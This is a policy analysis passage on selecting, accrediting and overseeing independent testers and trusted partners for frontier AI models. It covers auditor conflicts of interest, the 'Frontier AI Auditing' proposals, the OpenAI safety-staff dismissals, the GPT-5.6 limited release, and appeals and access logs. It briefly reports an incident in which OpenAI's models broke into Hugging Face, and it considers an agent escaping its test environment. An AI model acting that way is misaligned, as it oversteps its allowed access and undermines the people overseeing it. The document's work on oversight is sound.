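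Government approval of a private tester doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The US AI Safety Institute, before it became CAISI, agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. Developers could take the tests voluntarily and, as Scale AI put it, "choose whether to share the results" with the institute, so they could keep a bad result from the government. In June 2025 Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale, which gave one developer a large interest in a firm that was supposed to test its rivals.

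The six companies that signed President Trump's accord in September have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They aim to have independent committees of their boards meet to review compliance by the end of January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility that Congress will later turn the steps into law, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

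The accord also leaves "independent" undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a company could satisfy the accord by hiring a firm that had helped design the safety controls under review, or by agreeing on a scope that omits the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does have this gap. OpenAI has already presented its embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the accord.

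### What *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes

The fullest plan for making private testers independent is in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. They observe that developers usually admit testers under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can strongly influence when a test happens, what it covers and what the tester publishes. They propose these rules for auditors:

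- Disclose every financial relationship with the company.
- Work on standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor.
- Wait for a cooling-off period before moving from an AI company to an auditor, or from an auditor to an AI company.

They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One possibility is a common fund that every developer pays into, with someone other than the developer assigning the auditor. The audit firm in the example above would then lose no money by writing a harsh report.

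The people best able to find a fault in a company's training methods have often just left that company, and the cooling-off rule makes them wait a year. The wait protects against favouritism and grudges, but by the end of it some of what they know will be out of date.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state how much confidence their findings deserve, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. They recommend the first, AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI. AAL-2, which they suggest as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements, and examine the whole company as well as the model. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered.

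Apollo's work at OpenAI falls somewhere between the first two levels. Apollo sees unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, which is deeper access than outside testers usually get. But it examines four specific claims rather than the company as a whole, and it partly relies on OpenAI to confirm what employees say. A favourable report would be good evidence about those claims, but not about other matters such as how well OpenAI guards its weights.

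An audit can also go out of date within days because companies keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply.

To oversee auditors, the paper proposes accreditation and an "auditor of auditors". This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would write standards for the government to approve and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and AVERI, which would do some of this auditing. That is a reason to be careful with its case for more auditing, but less so with its independence rules, which would mostly restrict its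 authors' organisations.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked METR to independently investigate the same incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. METR published its report in late August.

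The three give different accounts of their dismissals. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had said, orally but not in writing, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak added. According to Wang, the stated reason was that Wang had opened an executive's email. Wang said that OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting and that its IT staff had failed to act on a request to remove it. Balesni believes that the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

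OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three researchers, and did not connect their dismissal with METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

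Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the violations and Korbak's account rests on a conversation that the company hasn't confirmed. A company must be able to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and it may have good reasons for not discussing the details. The fears expressed in the letter have only partly come true. OpenAI signed up METR again six weeks later, but on terms that Korbak regards as a retreat from Altman's promise.

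Whatever the reason for the dismissals, testers depend on people inside the company. An engineer who knows which training run went wrong can save a visiting team weeks of searching, but engineers will be less willing to help if they think they could be fired for it. A testing agreement could reduce that fear by stating what employees may tell an assessor and naming someone outside the safety team's management to settle doubtful cases before anyone is disciplined.

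### Trusted partners and GPT-5.6

A trusted partner usually wants to use a model, for example to find flaws in its own control software, rather than to evaluate it. The White House's June order doesn't specify what happens if the developer and the government disagree about which partners to choose.

Later that month, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science policy office asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

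OpenAI agreed to the request. Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" and hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. The company could formally have refused, but the request must have been hard to turn down. Earlier in June, the Commerce Department had used its order about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to show what it could do to a company's products overnight.

The delay may well have been sensible, since it gave some defenders a head start. But the choice of partners also has commercial effects. If one bank can use the model to fix its systems and a competitor can't, the first is safer for reasons unrelated to its own efforts. A hospital that officials overlooked wouldn't know it had been a candidate, or what to change to qualify next time.

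### The Federation of American Scientists' two remedies

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order, which it reads as having the NSA director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide whether each model meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. It also criticises the trusted-partner title for having no criteria, because without them nobody can assess whether an organisation deserves it.

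Its first remedy is for the Defense Department to name existing FFRDCs as independent assessors. It suggests four:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center;
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing;
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory;
- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

An assessor would act as an intermediary between the developer and the agencies, which would still make the final decision. This arrangement is based on FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service before officials authorise its use. Federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) have an advantage over private testers in this role because their sponsor agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' fees and have no stake in how a model is classified.

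The Federation accepts that another step would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the laboratories already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Time could still be short, because the government gets at most 30 days with a model. A ten-day assessment would use a third of that, unless the assessors worked alongside the NSA's testers.

A more serious weakness is that these laboratories are independent of the developers but not of the Pentagon. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre, so that centre is a poor choice to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong. Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute would be better choices because their sponsors are elsewhere in the Defense Department. An Energy Department laboratory would be even further removed.

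The second remedy is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the directors of the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be "function-based", presumably meaning that they would depend on what an organisation does, such as running a water system or maintaining widely used software. Organisations could then see whether they qualified, and favouritism would be easier to spot.

Publishing criteria would be easy, but it could create lasting problems. The criteria would give attackers a rough list of organisations likely to hold a powerful model. They would also make it harder to keep the group small, because every utility that met the standard could reasonably ask why it was left out. If each partner had a 1% chance per year of losing a login to an attacker, and these losses were independent, the chance of at least one loss per year would be about 18% with 20 partners and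 87% with 200. NIST could reduce these problems by publishing the criteria but not the partners' names, and by stating that organisations that meet the criteria are eligible but not guaranteed a place.

### The developer, the agency or a board

The decision could rest with the developer, with the government agency that runs the tests, or with a board independent of both.

| Decider | What it knows best | Whom it would wrongly exclude | Whom it would wrongly admit |
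|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | its model and trade secrets | critics with a record of harsh findings | lenient testers and valued customers |
| Testing agency | threats, secret tests and its own facility | strangers, foreigners and critics of the agency | familiar contractors |
| Independent board | the applicants' qualifications and conflicts | small teams without formal credentials | firms whose skill is mostly on paper |

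The developer has a good claim to a say, since it bears much of the loss if a tester leaks the model. It can also act fast, as Anthropic did after the incidents of July 2026, when it paused outside hacking tests without waiting for anyone's approval. But if the company alone decides, it could keep out testers whose findings might embarrass it. Vivek Chilukuri of the think tank CNAS (2026) made a similar objection to the voluntary scheme in the June order, calling it "untenable" to leave national security to the judgment and goodwill of a few companies. That objection is stronger for models that can break into hardened networks than for an ordinary chatbot.

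A testing agency is better placed to judge whether an applicant could be working for a foreign power. But its officials are likely to be too cautious about everyone else, because they will have to answer for admitting a team that leaks a model, while nobody will blame them for a fault that an excluded team would have found. Officials can also use access to reward friends and punish companies or researchers they dislike. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the order with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where some mix of published criteria, public comment and reviewable records limits such discretion. Those systems don't have to protect classified tests, but a testing firm's competence is seldom secret.

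An independent board has less reason to protect either the company or the agency, but it would have trouble finding members. Most people who can judge a testing firm have worked for an AI company, a testing firm or the government. A board would also be tempted to rely on certificates because they are easy to check. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and professional auditors understand controls and evidence, but that neither skill qualifies someone to judge the whole system. A board that admitted only large audit firms could get thorough reports from people who can't make the model fail.

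The other difficulty would be speed. Officials dealing with GPT-5.6 had days or weeks, so a board that met once a month would have been too slow to help them. But the board could have accredited a pool of testers and partners beforehand, as Britain's panel does with data researchers, and let officials choose from it when the model arrived. For routine audits, the board could assign a tester itself, and the developer could object to that tester by showing a conflict of interest or a security problem. The agency would keep control of its building and its secrets.

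None of this would give a board the power to make a company open its model. Unless Congress passed a law, the board's choices would bind only companies that agreed to follow them, and companies would probably agree only if customers, insurers or the government gave them an incentive.

### Reasons, appeals and inspection

The June order gives rejected applicants no rights they can enforce in court, so any right to challenge a decision would have to come from the framework, a contract or a new law. The easiest improvement is to require written reasons, so that an applicant rejected over an investor's stake in a rival developer, for example, can do something about it. If part of the reason is classified, officials can give the applicant a summary and keep the full version on file for a reviewer with the right clearance.

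Secrecy doesn't rule out an appeal. Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, gave people who were denied a security clearance or lost one a written explanation, as detailed as national security allowed, and a chance to appeal to a panel of at least three members, two of them from outside the security field. A similar panel could hear appeals from testing firms, as long as it ruled before the developer replaced the model to be tested. Ten working days seems a reasonable limit for appeals about a pre-release test, with a longer limit for those about general accreditation.

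After a leak, access logs make it possible to reconstruct what happened or to show that a tester wasn't responsible. They should record who used which version of a model, when, and with what permissions, and neither the tester nor the host should be able to edit them. A log of every prompt would reveal secret test questions to the company, which is the mutual-privacy problem Bucknall and colleagues identified. Instead, the host could log the kind and volume of operations, while the tester keeps an encrypted copy of the contents that only an inspector could ask to open.

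The procedure for removing a tester should depend on the reason. If an attacker seems to have taken over a login, or an agent has escaped from its test environment, whoever runs the computers must be able to cut access at once and explain afterwards. A company that wants to end a tester's work for any other reason should have to give notice and let the tester finish the report. Otherwise it could use the threat of removal to pressure the tester as effectively as the threat of non-renewal. When access ends, someone should also confirm that the tester has returned or destroyed everything the agreement covers.

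Reviewers should be able to see refusals as well as admissions. In the United States, the inspectors general of the NSA and the Commerce Department could sample decisions and compare them with the stated criteria. But inspectors general are part of the executive branch, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, so Congress needs its own access to the files. Its intelligence committees already handle classified material. In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee could examine GCHQ's part in admissions, and the Commons committee that studied UK AISI in November could examine the rest.

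Legislators can't review every case, but they could require yearly figures on how many organisations applied, how many got in, how long the decisions took and how many testers lost access. A report that listed ten admitted testers but omitted the rejected ones would be hard to judge. The government's count of disclosed software flaws has the same problem, because it leaves out the flaws the government kept secret.
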